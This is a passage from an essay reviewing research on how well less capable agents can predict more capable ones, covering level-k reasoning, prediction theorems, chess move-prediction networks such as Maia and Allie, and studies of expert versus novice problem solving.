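I'd be wary of applying these results directly to a game like chess. Ben-Porath assumes that each player can consider every strategy up to their complexity limit, so the limit affects only what they can carry out. A weak chess player's main problem is finding good moves. They also have no equivalent of the coin toss, since playing at random loses. The theorems cover how much memory it takes to exploit a pattern, but Vingean uncertainty is mostly about agents who discover strategies that we would have missed.

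### Depth of reasoning

In level-k models, the gap between players is the difference in how many steps of "I think that you think" reasoning they do. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the opponent. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on. If level 0 plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors, and level 3 plays rock again. A naive predictor who expects rock will be wrong about levels 1 and 2 but right about level 3.

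Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge note that the best response to an opponent who reasons at order k is to reason at order k + 1. If you reason at order k + 2, you are responding to a more sophisticated opponent than the one you have, so being further ahead doesn't help in itself. A very deep reasoner can do well only by working out how deeply the opponent reasons.

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, simulated agents that try to predict an opponent's moves and differ in theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others. A zero-order agent predicts the opponent only from past moves. A first-order agent also works out what it would do in the opponent's place, and relies on that prediction only if such predictions have been accurate so far. Each higher order adds one more hypothesis about the opponent.

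The agents played rock-paper-scissors, two variants with five moves, and a game called Limited Bidding. In Limited Bidding, each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5 and plays one per round, and the higher token wins. This requires some planning, because a player who plays the 5 early won't have it later. In all four games, an agent that plays at random can expect to break even.

First-order agents clearly beat zero-order agents, and second-order agents clearly beat first-order ones. De Weerd and colleagues report that in Limited Bidding, third-order agents scored close to zero against second-order agents, and a fourth order helped only in special circumstances. The other games showed the same diminishing returns. The second-order advantage isn't just a result of rock-paper-scissors having so few moves. In *Higher-order social cognition in rock-paper-scissors*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij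 (2012) found that it persists with more moves, as long as each move has only one best reply.

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, ran a similar simulation with five levels of agent, from 0 to 4. Each pair played up to 512 rounds of "hide and seek" (matching pennies), and the researchers repeated each match 500 times. Unlike in de Weerd's simulations, every level had a clear advantage over every lower one, but the advantage shrank as the difference in levels grew. More sophisticated agents made less accurate predictions because they had more possible opponents to tell apart.

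The weaker side's predictions were much worse. Level-0 agents were almost always wrong about what a level-1 agent would do next, far worse than guessing at random. In a game with two possible moves, though, a predictor who is always wrong could become always right by reversing every guess. The level-0 agent has enough information about its opponent, and would predict correctly with one more step of reasoning.

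This doesn't fit either view of a growing gap very well. The weaker player's predictions collapse abruptly at the smallest possible gap, one level. But a wider gap doesn't make the stronger player more successful, and a little extra reasoning restores the weaker player's accuracy. Such a gap would be alarming at first and then fairly easy to close. According to Veltman and colleagues, people typically rely on zero-order or first-order reasoning, so a slightly deeper thinker should have plenty of opportunities to fool them.

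The agents' goals also matter. Devaine and colleagues had them play "battle of the sexes" too, a game in which both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. Here level-0 agents predicted level-1 agents well, and level-1 agents did best when their partner was more sophisticated. Agents gained nothing by going beyond level 2. A more capable agent may therefore be easy to predict if it benefits from our predicting it correctly.

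Both sets of simulations depend on how the lowest level behaves, since every other level builds on it. They also use games with at most a handful of moves, where every possible strategy is easy to understand. The stronger agent surprises you only by knowing what you expect, never by finding a move you hadn't considered.

### A predictor for every simple sequence

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) asked how complex a predictor must be to predict every sequence up to a given complexity. He used Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a sequence. The predictor guesses each symbol in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s before seeing it, and succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes.

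For any predictor, we can easily construct a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. A program generates the sequence by repeatedly running the predictor and outputting the opposite of the symbol it guesses. This program is just a copy of the predictor plus a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.

It follows that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. Legg also shows that n plus a term proportional to log n is enough. Making the predictor probabilistic doesn't help, because the program can always output whichever symbol the predictor gives the lower probability. The lower bound also holds for complexity measures that include computing time, since reversing a guess takes almost no time.

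An agent that contains a copy of its predictor and a few extra lines of code could defeat all of the predictor's predictions without being much more capable. This is weaker evidence for a sharp threshold than it seems, because the theorem is about the worst case. It shows that a predictor of low complexity must fail on some simple sequence, not that it will fail on most of them or on the behaviour of any particular agent. A real agent would also need an accurate copy of its predictor, which nobody has for a human being.

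Greater complexity doesn't necessarily make an agent harder to predict. A random string of a million bits followed by endless zeros is a very complex sequence, but a program that always guesses 0 will make no mistakes after the first million bits. So a simple predictor can eventually predict some sequences without error even when they are vastly more complex than itself.

Legg also proved that if a program takes fewer than 2^n steps to produce the nth symbol, for all large n, then one fixed, simple predictor can learn its output. After n symbols, the predictor runs every program up to n bits long for 2^(n+1) steps each and uses the first one that matches the symbols so far. It can therefore learn to predict any agent that acts at a reasonable speed. The method is unusable in practice, since after 100 symbols it could require more than 10^60 steps. The main obstacle to predicting such an agent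 is therefore computing time, which matters much more than the predictor's complexity.

### Short secrets

Pseudorandom numbers, the earlier example of data with almost no learnable structure, rely on this. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a much longer string of bits, and without the seed, no efficient method can predict the next bit noticeably better than guessing. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the seed. Cryptographers build these generators on the assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

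Suppose a very simple machine plays matching pennies using a pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed. Everyone knows the program, but the seed is secret. After a few hundred rounds, the moves almost certainly fit only one seed, so in principle you have enough information to predict every later move. But you would have to find that seed among 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possibilities. At a billion seeds per second, this would take about 10^22 years. A 40-bit seed would take 18 minutes.

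Your accuracy jumps from 50% to 100% once you know the seed. If trying every seed is the best method, a computer a million times faster still needs 10^16 years, so the extra speed does not noticeably improve your predictions. But learning 100 of the seed's 128 bits from a careless operator would reduce the search to under a second.

The threshold depends on who has the secret and how long it is, not on general intelligence. A trivial program can therefore be unpredictable even to the most capable agent in the world. A clever opponent could still avoid the 2^128 search by finding a flaw in the generator or tricking someone into revealing the seed.

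A sharp drop in our ability to predict an agent therefore isn't enough to show that it is far more capable than us. Unpredictability also helps an agent much less than skill does. In matching pennies, the generator can at best break even against a good opponent. In chess, it would lose even to weak players, for the same reason that RandomBlue does worse than Deep Blue.

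## Chess records: predicting players of different strength

Chess players, unlike players of matching pennies, often surprise an opponent with a move the opponent hadn't considered, and online games record every move. Lichess, a free chess website, has hosted over a billion games between players with known ratings, and researchers have used them to train programs that predict human moves. Training a program on weak players' games and testing it on strong players' games shows how much accuracy it loses as the gap in strength grows.

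### Networks that imitate one level of player

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that each imitate chess players of a particular strength. Each network trained on 12 million games in which both players' ratings fell in the same 100-point band, with one network for each band from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. The average rating on Lichess was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

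Maia is based on AlphaZero's design, but it was trained on human games instead of self-play, to predict the move a person would play rather than find the best one. Given the position and the last few moves, it assigns a probability to each possible reply without searching through future moves. Adding that search, as chess engines do, made its predictions 5–10 percentage points less accurate.

The researchers tested every network on every band, using 10,000 separate games from each. They excluded openings and rushed moves, as such tests usually do, which left about 500,000 positions per band. Every network was most accurate at predicting players close to the level it had trained on. The 1100 network reached its highest accuracy, 50.8%, on players rated 1200–1299, and the 1900 network reached 52.9% on its own band. Accuracy was lowest, at 46%, when the 1900 network predicted 1100-rated players.

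The University of Toronto CSSLab, which developed Maia, was surprised to find that an "1100-rated style" exists. When someone makes a terrible mistake, such as leaving their queen undefended, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. No network could have learned to do this if weaker players' blunders were random.

Because the nine networks were trained separately, their predictions can change erratically from one rating level to the next. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) describe a puzzle with a checkmate in one move, which the 1100 network found and the 1700 network missed. Their model, also called Maia-2, is a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. The probability it assigned to the checkmate rose steadily from 22% at a rating of 1100 to 45% at 1900.

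In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), Zhang, Jacob and colleagues built Allie, which treats a game as a sequence of moves and predicts the next one much as a language model predicts the next word. They trained it on 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes. Allie correctly predicted the player's move in 55.7% of 884,049 test positions. The most accurate of these programs is now Maia-3, from May 2026, which scores 57.1% on the same positions according to *Chessformer*. Maia-2 scores 52.0%, and the original Maia scores 51.6% when it always uses the network closest to the player's rating.

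### Accuracy across skill levels

Tang and colleagues divided players into three groups by their Lichess rating and measured how many of each group's moves the programs matched. The top group, which they call "Master", includes anyone rated 2000 or more, a threshold well below a chess master's usual standard.

| Predictor | Below 1600 | 1600–1999 | 2000 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 network | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
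| 1500 network | 50.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| 1900 network | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

The 1100 network's match rate was 5.6 percentage points lower for the strongest group than for the weakest, a fairly small loss with no sudden drop. The network missed 54 of every 100 moves by the strongest group, while Maia-2, whose training also included strong players' games, missed 46. So imitating the wrong level accounts for only about eight of those 54 misses.

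The 1900 network was also less accurate on weaker players, matching 4.7 percentage points fewer of the weakest group's moves than of the strongest group's. If the strongest group were hard to predict because of its greater skill, we might expect accuracy to fall much more when predicting stronger players than when predicting weaker ones. But each network gives the typical move of its own level and doesn't work out what someone at a different level would do, so the table mostly shows how differently the levels play.

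The probabilities that the networks assigned to moves follow a less consistent pattern. Tang and colleagues report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits. On another set of positions, the 1100 network's average surprisal was 2.34 bits per move for the weakest group and 2.59 for the strongest, so it rose with the rating gap, as expected. However, the 1900 network had lower surprisal than the 1100 network for all three groups, including 2.15 bits for the weakest. If the two sets of positions are comparable, the 1900 network seems to have assigned better probabilities to weak players' moves even though its first choice was right less often.

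A much cruder method also shows a gradual change. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (Zhong, Huang and Greenberg, 2025) trained seven models, one per skill group, to predict each move from the previous four without any representation of the board. Each model generally had its lowest perplexity on games from its own group. The paper then assigned each game to the group whose model had the lowest total surprisal over the first 16 half-moves. This was correct 31.7% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Neighbouring groups evidently play such similar openings that it's hard to tell the groups apart. *UniMaia*, which prompts a network in ordinary language to play at a given rating, likewise found that the network's choices varied continuously with the rating.

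### Small differences per move, large differences per game

As the rating gap between players grows, their results change much faster than their moves do. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured how often the 1100 network picked the same move as the networks for higher ratings. The table compares those figures with the Elo formula's expected score for the weaker player at the same rating gap. It also gives the chance that the networks would agree ten times in a row, assuming each agreement is independent of the others.

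| Rating gap | Networks agree on a move | Networks agree on ten moves in a row | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 79% | 9% | 24% |
| 400 | 74% | 5% | 9% |
| 600 | 69% | 2.4% | 3% |
| 800 | 65% | 1.3% | 1% |

The networks for 1100- and 1900-rated players agree on about two moves in three, but an 1100-rated player could expect to score only about 1% against a 1900-rated one. In a forty-move game, the two networks would disagree about 14 times, and the weaker player could lose by making a serious mistake in just one or two of those positions.

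Tests of the chess model Allie show how much playing strength can depend on a few moves. Zhang and colleagues tested several versions of it in 7,483 Lichess games against 2,412 people. Without search, Allie was a reasonable match for weaker players, but against opponents rated 2500 it performed like a player rated only 2136. When it was allowed to look ahead, searching longer in positions where it predicted that a person would stop to think, its performance against those opponents rose almost 400 points, to 2528. Across all levels, however, its move-matching accuracy rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%, so someone watching the moves would barely have noticed the change.

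The ten-move column shows only roughly how much faster plans become unforeseeable than single moves do, because disagreements probably cluster in the complicated parts of a game. Zhong and colleagues' models did worst around the fiftieth half-move, and Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy jumps near the end of a game. Suppose the 1100 and 1900 networks agree on 85% of moves in simple stretches and 45% in complicated ones, with an equal number of moves in each. They still agree on 65% of moves overall, but the chance that they agree on ten in a row is about 10%, compared with 1.3% if disagreements were spread evenly. Nearly all of that 10% comes from the simple stretches, where foreseeing the next ten moves is least useful.

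A predictor can also foresee a plan without naming every move. If you expect an attack on your king, it may not matter whether the knight or the bishop moves first. Requiring the predictor to match ten moves exactly therefore makes plans look harder to foresee than they are.

The table may also exaggerate the effect of skill, because separately trained networks will disagree for reasons unrelated to ratings. Maia-2 uses the same network for every level. Changing the rating of the player to move changes Maia-2's choice in at most 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating changes it in at most 6%. So raising Maia-2's rating setting across its whole range makes about as much difference as switching from the original 1100 network to the 1300 one. At 78% agreement, ten moves in a row would match about 8% of the time. But Maia-2 may understate the real differences between players, because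 Tang and colleagues designed it to change smoothly with skill.

Real people are harder to predict than these networks because they are less consistent. The 1100 network predicts 51.5% of moves by players rated below 1600, so it would match ten in a row about once in 760 attempts. Its accuracy is 45.9% for players rated 2000 or more, so it would match ten of their moves in a row about once in 2,400 attempts. The drop of 5.6 percentage points per move cuts the chance of predicting all ten moves by about two-thirds. But even a predictor of roughly the right level fails more than 99% of the time, so most of the difficulty of predicting a long sequence doesn't come from the capability gap.

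### Engines that differ in strength or method

Chess engines are more consistent than people, so comparing them removes much of the noise. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited how many half-moves ahead Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, could search. They also tested Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, at several stages of training. All the positions came from human games.

Within a family of chess engines, a larger gap in strength usually means less agreement on moves. Stockfish at depth 15 chose the same move as Stockfish at depth 11 in 69% of positions. Its agreement was 63% with the depth 9 version, 47% with depth 5 and 45% with depth 1. The strongest version of Leela agreed with the next strongest on 62% of moves and with the weakest on 28%.

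Agreement between engine families was much lower than their strength would suggest. The strongest Leela matched Stockfish at depth 15 only 47% of the time, no more often than Stockfish at depth 5 did. Equally good moves may account for some of these disagreements, but the same version of Leela agreed with the Maia network for 1900-rated players 63% of the time, and even with the one for 1100-rated players 57% of the time. Maia's networks were trained to play like amateurs, but they share Leela's basic design. Stockfish chooses moves very differently, using a fast search and, in the version tested, evaluation rules written by human experts.

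The 1900 network matched 63% of Leela's moves but at best 52.9% of people's, so it predicted a far stronger engine better than it predicted the players it had learned to imitate. This would be surprising if unpredictability depended mainly on the capability gap, but much of human unpredictability may come from inconsistency. The comparison calls for caution because Leela was choosing moves in positions that people had created. Two engines playing each other might reach stranger positions, where a network trained on amateurs would be less useful.

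Being much stronger than someone doesn't make their moves easy to predict. The versions of Stockfish matched only 33–41% of human moves. All of them did better on 1900-rated players than on 1100-rated ones, even the version that could search only one half-move ahead. A weakened engine is easier to beat, but it doesn't play like a weak person. The version that searched deepest was the best at predicting players of almost every level, since people often find the best move.

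### Why strong players can be easier to predict

Good moves are easier to predict than bad ones. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found this for Maia and Leela, and Tang and colleagues found it for Maia-2. Prediction accuracy also rises when the best move is much better than the second best. Such a position may have only one good move and a dozen bad ones, and the good move is often easy to predict because it is obvious, such as recapturing a piece.

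Stronger players make more good moves, so their moves match an engine's choices more often. In Tang and colleagues' test, Stockfish at depth 15 matched 36.9% of moves by players rated below 1600, 39.8% by those between 1600 and 1999, and 44.6% by those rated 2000 or more. Kenneth Regan's anti-cheating system relies on this relationship, and he and the computer scientist Guy Haworth have also used it to estimate skill. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (Zhou, Fu and Yang, 2026) describes measures like theirs as "intrinsic" ratings, which judge players by how far their moves deviate from optimal play instead of by their results.

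A predictor that has seen enough games by strong players should therefore find them easier to predict, at least up to a point. In *ChessMimic*, Johnson (2026) trained a separate network for each 100-point rating band and beat Maia-2 in all of them. Accuracy rose with each successive band, from 51.1% for players below 1000 to 55.3% for those between 1400 and 1500, according to the *ChessMimic* page on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results. Wizwand's *blitz sample* page lists the best results by any program on the same kind of test for higher bands: 58.5% for players between 1800 and 1900, 59.3% for 1900 to 2000, and 60.6% for 2100 to 2200.

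*Chessformer* explains the pattern by separating two reasons why a player can be hard to predict. Weak players are unsophisticated, so a program quickly learns nearly everything it can about them, but it still gets about half their moves wrong because they are erratic. This is a higher H(p) in the cross-entropy formula. Strong players are more consistent, but D(p‖q) can be larger for them because a program may miss the considerations behind their moves.

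If that's right, a more powerful predictor should help most with strong players, and it does. Enlarging Maia-3 improved its predictions several times more for strong play than for weak play. It beat earlier non-searching programs by up to five percentage points for very strong players, and by 1.4 points overall. Information about earlier moves, however, helped most with weak players, possibly because it gives clues about an erratic player's habits.

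Searching ahead improved predictions only for strong players. It made the original Maia worse at predicting players rated between 1100 and 1900, but it made Allie better at predicting those rated 2300 or more. This fits the idea that experts' moves depend on calculations that a predictor has to partly reproduce, whereas weaker players mostly choose moves that look natural.

Maia-3's accuracy drops again for players above 2600. *Chessformer* leaves open whether these players are inherently less predictable or the program isn't good enough yet. I think the second explanation is probably the one to test first, because larger networks have helped so much with strong players and there are far fewer games by the very best to learn from. Either way, the decline isn't good evidence of a fixed limit on prediction, because extra resources were still improving predictions of strong play.

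### An imitation of a weak player is not a weak player making a prediction

The biggest weakness of this evidence is that the 1100 network predicts the move that 1100-rated players usually make, even when a stronger player is moving. The researchers then check whether the stronger player made that move. A real 1100-rated player trying to predict a master's move would know that the master is better. They might distrust their first idea, look for a hidden point behind an odd-looking sacrifice, or spend half an hour on a move that the master played in seconds. This could make them more accurate than the network.

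They could also be less accurate, because the network pools the choices of a huge number of players. Suppose that in some position, 1100-rated players choose between four moves with probabilities of 50%, 20%, 15% and 15%. A network that always names the favourite will be right half the time. A single 1100-rated player who names the move they would make themselves will match another such player with probability

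0.5² + 0.2² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.335

or about a third of the time. Two people can have the same rating, and even the same habits on average, and still be poor predictors of each other.

Pooling can also remove mistakes. If 60% of weak players find the master's move and the other 40% go wrong in various ways, the network will predict the master's move every time, although a player picked at random would miss it 40% of the time. *Transcendence* (2024) tested this by training models only on Lichess games by players below a rating limit. The models could play better than those players when made to stick more closely to their most likely moves. The 1100 network's first choices may therefore be better than those of a typical 1100-rated player, which would make its 45.9% match with the strongest group too high an estimate for a single player.

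Models that imitate strong players have the opposite problem and play too weakly. Without search, Allie scored only 11.1% against opponents rated above 2400, despite having learned from games at that level. It could still match many of their moves, but only after learning from a large record of such players' games. There is no such record for an agent that doesn't exist yet, so Maia-3's success with strong players may not carry over to the first encounter with a more capable agent.

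None of these studies asked people to guess the moves of stronger players. Researchers could do this by showing players of many ratings the same positions from masters' games and asking which move they would play and how likely each move is to be the master's. If amateurs' forecasts predicted the master's moves no better than their own choices did, the imitation networks would be a reasonable stand-in for amateur forecasters. If the forecasts were much better, the networks would exaggerate how fast predictions get worse as the gap in strength grows. Giving some players extra time or an engine would show how much of the remaining difference they could make up.

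## Laboratory studies of how experts and novices see a problem

Networks trained on chess games show how often weaker players' usual moves differ from stronger players' moves, but not why. A novice may fail to foresee an expert's move because it never occurs to them, because they consider it and wrongly reject it, or because they don't look far enough ahead to see why it works. The cause affects what help would be useful. A few more minutes may be enough for a novice who stopped searching too early, but one who never thought of the right move could use those minutes to analyse the wrong ones.

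Psychologists have studied how people of different skill levels solve the same problem. Like the Lichess players, the participants made their own choices rather than predicting someone else's, so the experiments provide only indirect evidence of how well a novice would predict an expert.

### Which moves players consider

Between 1938 and 1943, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move in an unfamiliar position from a real game (*Thought and Choice in Chess*, 1978). For one position, he compared five grandmasters with five "experts", strong players below master level.

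| Average per player | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking time | 9.6 minutes | 12.8 minutes |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Deepest line examined, in half-moves | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Possible moves mentioned, at any depth | 35 | 31 |

The two groups' searches looked similar, but their choices were very different. Four of the five grandmasters would almost certainly have won from the position, while all five experts missed the chance. De Groot concluded that their thinking must differ in a "qualitative" way, with the grandmasters seeing almost at once where to look and judging the resulting positions more accurately. With only five players per group, though, he could easily have missed a modest difference in search. Players' deepest lines ranged from 3 to 10 half-moves among the experts and from 5 to 10 among the grandmasters.

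These averages don't show whether the experts overlooked the winning move or considered and rejected it, but de Groot's record of one weaker player is more informative. In 16 minutes, this player began or resumed an analysis ten times but examined only four different first moves. None of them was the capture that the grandmaster Paul Keres judged to be winning. In 28 minutes, another weak player examined nine different moves, about twice the grandmasters' average, and never returned to any of them. So a weak player can consider as many moves as a grandmaster and still miss the best one, and considering more moves may not help if the player examines each only briefly.

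The 19 players considered 22 of the 56 legal moves in this position between them, and each considered about 4.8 on average. A player who tried to predict another's move from their own candidates alone would therefore have had no opinion on most of those 22. The players may have considered more moves than they mentioned. Alexander Alekhine, then world champion, gave little more than a summary of his thoughts.

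A later study, *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011), repeated the procedure with 22 players. Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the weaker players, but the findings supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) found in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* that the first move a player thought of was usually much better than a random legal move. This makes it more likely that a fairly skilled predictor will at least think of a stronger player's move, particularly in ordinary positions. But the first move a player thinks of may not be the best one available.

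According to eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012), Moxley and colleagues (2012) gave chess players complex positions and varied how long they could deliberate before choosing a move. More thought led to better moves by both experts and less skilled players. The weaker players could therefore often find the better move, even if it wasn't the first to come to mind. But if both sides get extra time, the stronger player improves too, so a predictor benefits most when only the predictor has more time.

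The kind of position also matters. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) asked players in three skill groups for a quick choice of move, then other candidates, and finally the best move. The less skilled players had more trouble with tactical positions, where consequences follow within a few moves, than with strategic ones, especially under time pressure. A hurried novice may therefore foresee an expert's general plan more easily than a tactical move.

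### Recognising familiar patterns

De Groot believed that experience lets a master see immediately what a position is about, and in 1944 he tested this with a memory task. Four players of different levels looked at positions from master games, usually for two to five seconds, and then described or rebuilt them. Max Euwe, a former world champion, scored 93%, as did de Groot himself, who served as the master. The expert scored 68% and the weakest player 51%.

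In one position, De Groot remembered what the pieces could do better than he remembered which pieces were there. A black pawn stood by mistake where a bishop should have been. He hadn't noticed the error, but he was convinced that Black must have another bishop and tried to work out where it was. He ruled out one square because a bishop there would have attacked a pawn that he remembered as attacked only once, and another because he remembered that Black could castle.

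Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, ran a similar test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner, who each saw a position for five seconds. In middlegame positions with about 25 pieces, they correctly placed about 16, 8 and 4 pieces respectively. On a second set of positions, taken from chess puzzles, they scored 81%, 49% and 33%. But when Chase and Simon scattered the pieces randomly, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. (Larger experiments have since shown that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards.)

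Chase and Simon attributed the master's advantage to chunks, familiar groups of pieces that a player remembers as a unit. They counted pieces as part of the same chunk if the player placed them within two seconds of each other. In real positions, the master's chunks averaged 2.5 pieces, compared with 2.1 for the amateur and 1.9 for the beginner. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were of common types, such as a chain of pawns or a castled king with the pieces around it.

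Chase and Simon thought that masters find good moves because familiar patterns bring to mind the moves that usually go with them, whereas weaker players spend a lot of time analysing bad moves. If so, a beginner who doesn't recognise a pattern may never think of the master's move. Their experiment is only indirect evidence for this idea, since it tested memory for pieces and not for moves. It also gives little support to the idea of a sharp break between skill levels. The amateur fell between the beginner and the master on all of these measures, and with only one person at each level, nobody could tell a break from an ordinary difference between individuals.

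The random boards show how much the gap depends on the domain. The master lost nearly all of the advantage when the pieces no longer formed positions like those in real games, so the advantage didn't come from a generally better memory. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise as domain-specific knowledge that leads to reliably superior performance, in fields as different as firefighting, medicine and typing.

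The capability gap between two players can vary even within chess. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009) tested players who specialised in different openings. In positions from their own specialty, players remembered and solved problems about as well as people one standard deviation stronger. A player's overall rating can therefore misrepresent their skill in a particular position. Someone who has studied an opening for years might predict a stronger opponent's moves there quite well, then lose track when the game reaches less familiar positions.

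### Seeing a different problem

Chess players of every level see the same pieces and know the same legal moves, but a novice and an expert in physics may disagree about what kind of problem they face. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight advanced physics PhD students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 mechanics problems into groups with similar solutions. The undergraduates, who had taken one course in mechanics, mostly sorted the problems by surface features, such as whether they involved a pendulum or a sloping surface. The PhD students sorted them by the principle needed to solve them, such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law. Wolf (2012), in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, credits the experiment with firmly establishing this contrast, which many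 later studies adopted.

For example, suppose a block slides without friction down a curved ramp and ends up 5 metres lower, and you want to know its final speed. A novice who sees a slope problem may try to calculate the force along the ramp. Since the steepness keeps changing, they would have to add up the force's effect over the whole curve. An expert who sees an energy problem writes

mgh = ½mv²

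where m is the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, h the drop in height and v the final speed. The mass cancels, so v = √(2gh), or about 9.9 metres per second, whatever the shape of the ramp. The same line of algebra gives the speed of a pendulum after it swings down 5 metres. The expert therefore puts the ramp and the pendulum in the same group, and the novice puts them in different ones.

This is the best psychological evidence that the gap between novice and expert can be a difference in kind. How you represent a problem determines which options you look for. A chess novice could in principle find the master's move by searching longer, because the rules generate every possible move. But a physics novice who spends another hour on the ramp problem will probably calculate more forces. If asked to predict the expert's next step, they might not think of comparing the energy at the top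 and bottom, so they couldn't give it even a low probability.

On a straight ramp, the novice can still get the right answer by calculating the force, with a little more work. The difference in representation matters most when the novice's method becomes unmanageable, so two people who see a problem differently can still agree on many answers.

Comparing PhD students with beginners also can't show what happens in between. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh gave a similar task to three introductory classes, each with more than a hundred students, and compared them with graduate students. They found a wide distribution of expertise instead of two distinct groups. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, they reused some problems from the 1981 study and again got results that contrasted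 with its findings.

Expertise can vary gradually across people even if each person changes suddenly. In a single afternoon, a student might go from never thinking of energy to thinking of it immediately. But expertise in mechanics requires many such ideas, and people acquire them at different times. *Role of Analogical Reasoning in the Induction of Problem Categories* investigated one way this could happen, in which people learn which problems belong together by comparing them.

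The effect on prediction then depends on how many ideas a solution combines. Suppose a predictor knows half of the ideas that an expert uses, and each solution draws on those ideas at random. The predictor could foresee half of the solutions that use one idea, but only an eighth of those that use three. Someone who knows 90% of the ideas could foresee 90% of the one-idea solutions and 73% of the three-idea solutions. So although learning proceeds in small steps, a predictor who is missing quite a few ideas could foresee almost none of the expert's more complicated solutions.

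### How people improve with practice

Following the same people as they learn can show whether the gap closes gradually. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) followed 30 people as they played an unfamiliar game against computer opponents over five sessions. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 10^16 possible positions, far too many to memorise, but it is simple enough for researchers to model people's choices in detail.

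The researchers' model values each position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a space for the fourth, and then looks ahead along the most promising lines. It overlooks some patterns at random, as an inattentive person would. After the researchers fitted it to individual players in a separate experiment, it correctly predicted 40.8% of moves that weren't used to fit it. They could then use the fitted model to estimate each learner's planning depth, meaning the length of the best line of play that the learner considers.

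Over the five sessions, participants improved by about 90 Elo points, enough to score 63% against their former selves. Their planning depth rose steadily, by about one move in total. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 points of the improvement and overlooking fewer patterns accounts for 46. Participants got slightly worse at judging how much each pattern was worth, which reduced the gain by about 7 points. These three changes don't account for the remaining 15 or so points.

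In this game, novices failed mainly because they overlooked things or didn't look far enough ahead, and seldom because they misjudged what they saw. Their oversights were also inconsistent. A novice who misses a pattern on one turn may notice it on the next, so novices can still consider the expert's move, but they do so less often than they should.

Users of a mobile app improved in the same gradual way, in a sample of 1,000 who had each played at least 100 games. Their planning depth rose by nearly one move, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their judgment was poorer than the laboratory participants' at the start, and it improved as they played.

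Van Opheusden and colleagues also linked pattern recognition to planning. Stronger players were better at remembering and rebuilding the specific patterns that the model uses to evaluate positions. If they can evaluate each position faster, they have time to look further ahead. Small improvements in how people see the board could therefore gradually deepen their plans, without their ever switching to a completely different way of thinking.

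Extra time alone was less useful than practice. In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time they planned further ahead but didn't play better, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns. Moxley and colleagues did find a benefit from extra time in chess, perhaps because careful calculation helped in the positions they used. A predictor with extra time may need a reason to use it well, such as knowing that the position contains something worth finding.

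Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, note that the four-in-a-row game is relatively simple. Its important patterns are also easy to see. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that chess and Go, by contrast, have many patterns that people learn only through long experience or from a teacher. Physics students likewise learn about energy from people who already understand it. These experiments show that training can move people towards an expert's way of seeing a problem, but they don't test whether a predictor could discover that way of seeing alone when only the agent being predicted has it.

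## Experiments in which people judge others more or less skilled than themselves

Other experiments have asked people to anticipate or rate someone else, sometimes someone they know to be more capable. The less capable person can be wrong about what the other will do, how much better the other is, or who will win, and can make one of these mistakes without the others. Vingean uncertainty is mainly about what the other will do, but a person who doesn't realise how good their opponent is has no reason to expect to lose.

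### A number-guessing game

In one common experiment, each player privately picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to 70% of the group's average wins. The only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices where no player could do better by changing only their own, is for everyone to pick 0, but people rarely start by picking 0.

If the average in the last round was 40, a player who expects the others to stay around 40 picks 28, which is 70% of 40. A player who expects the others to pick 28 picks 20, and one who expects 20 picks 14. If three players make these picks, the average is 20.7 and the target is 14.5, so 14 wins. If a perfect reasoner who picks 0 replaces the third player, the average falls to 16 and the target to 11.2, so the player who picked 20 wins. As in the level-k models, reasoning more steps ahead doesn't help by itself.

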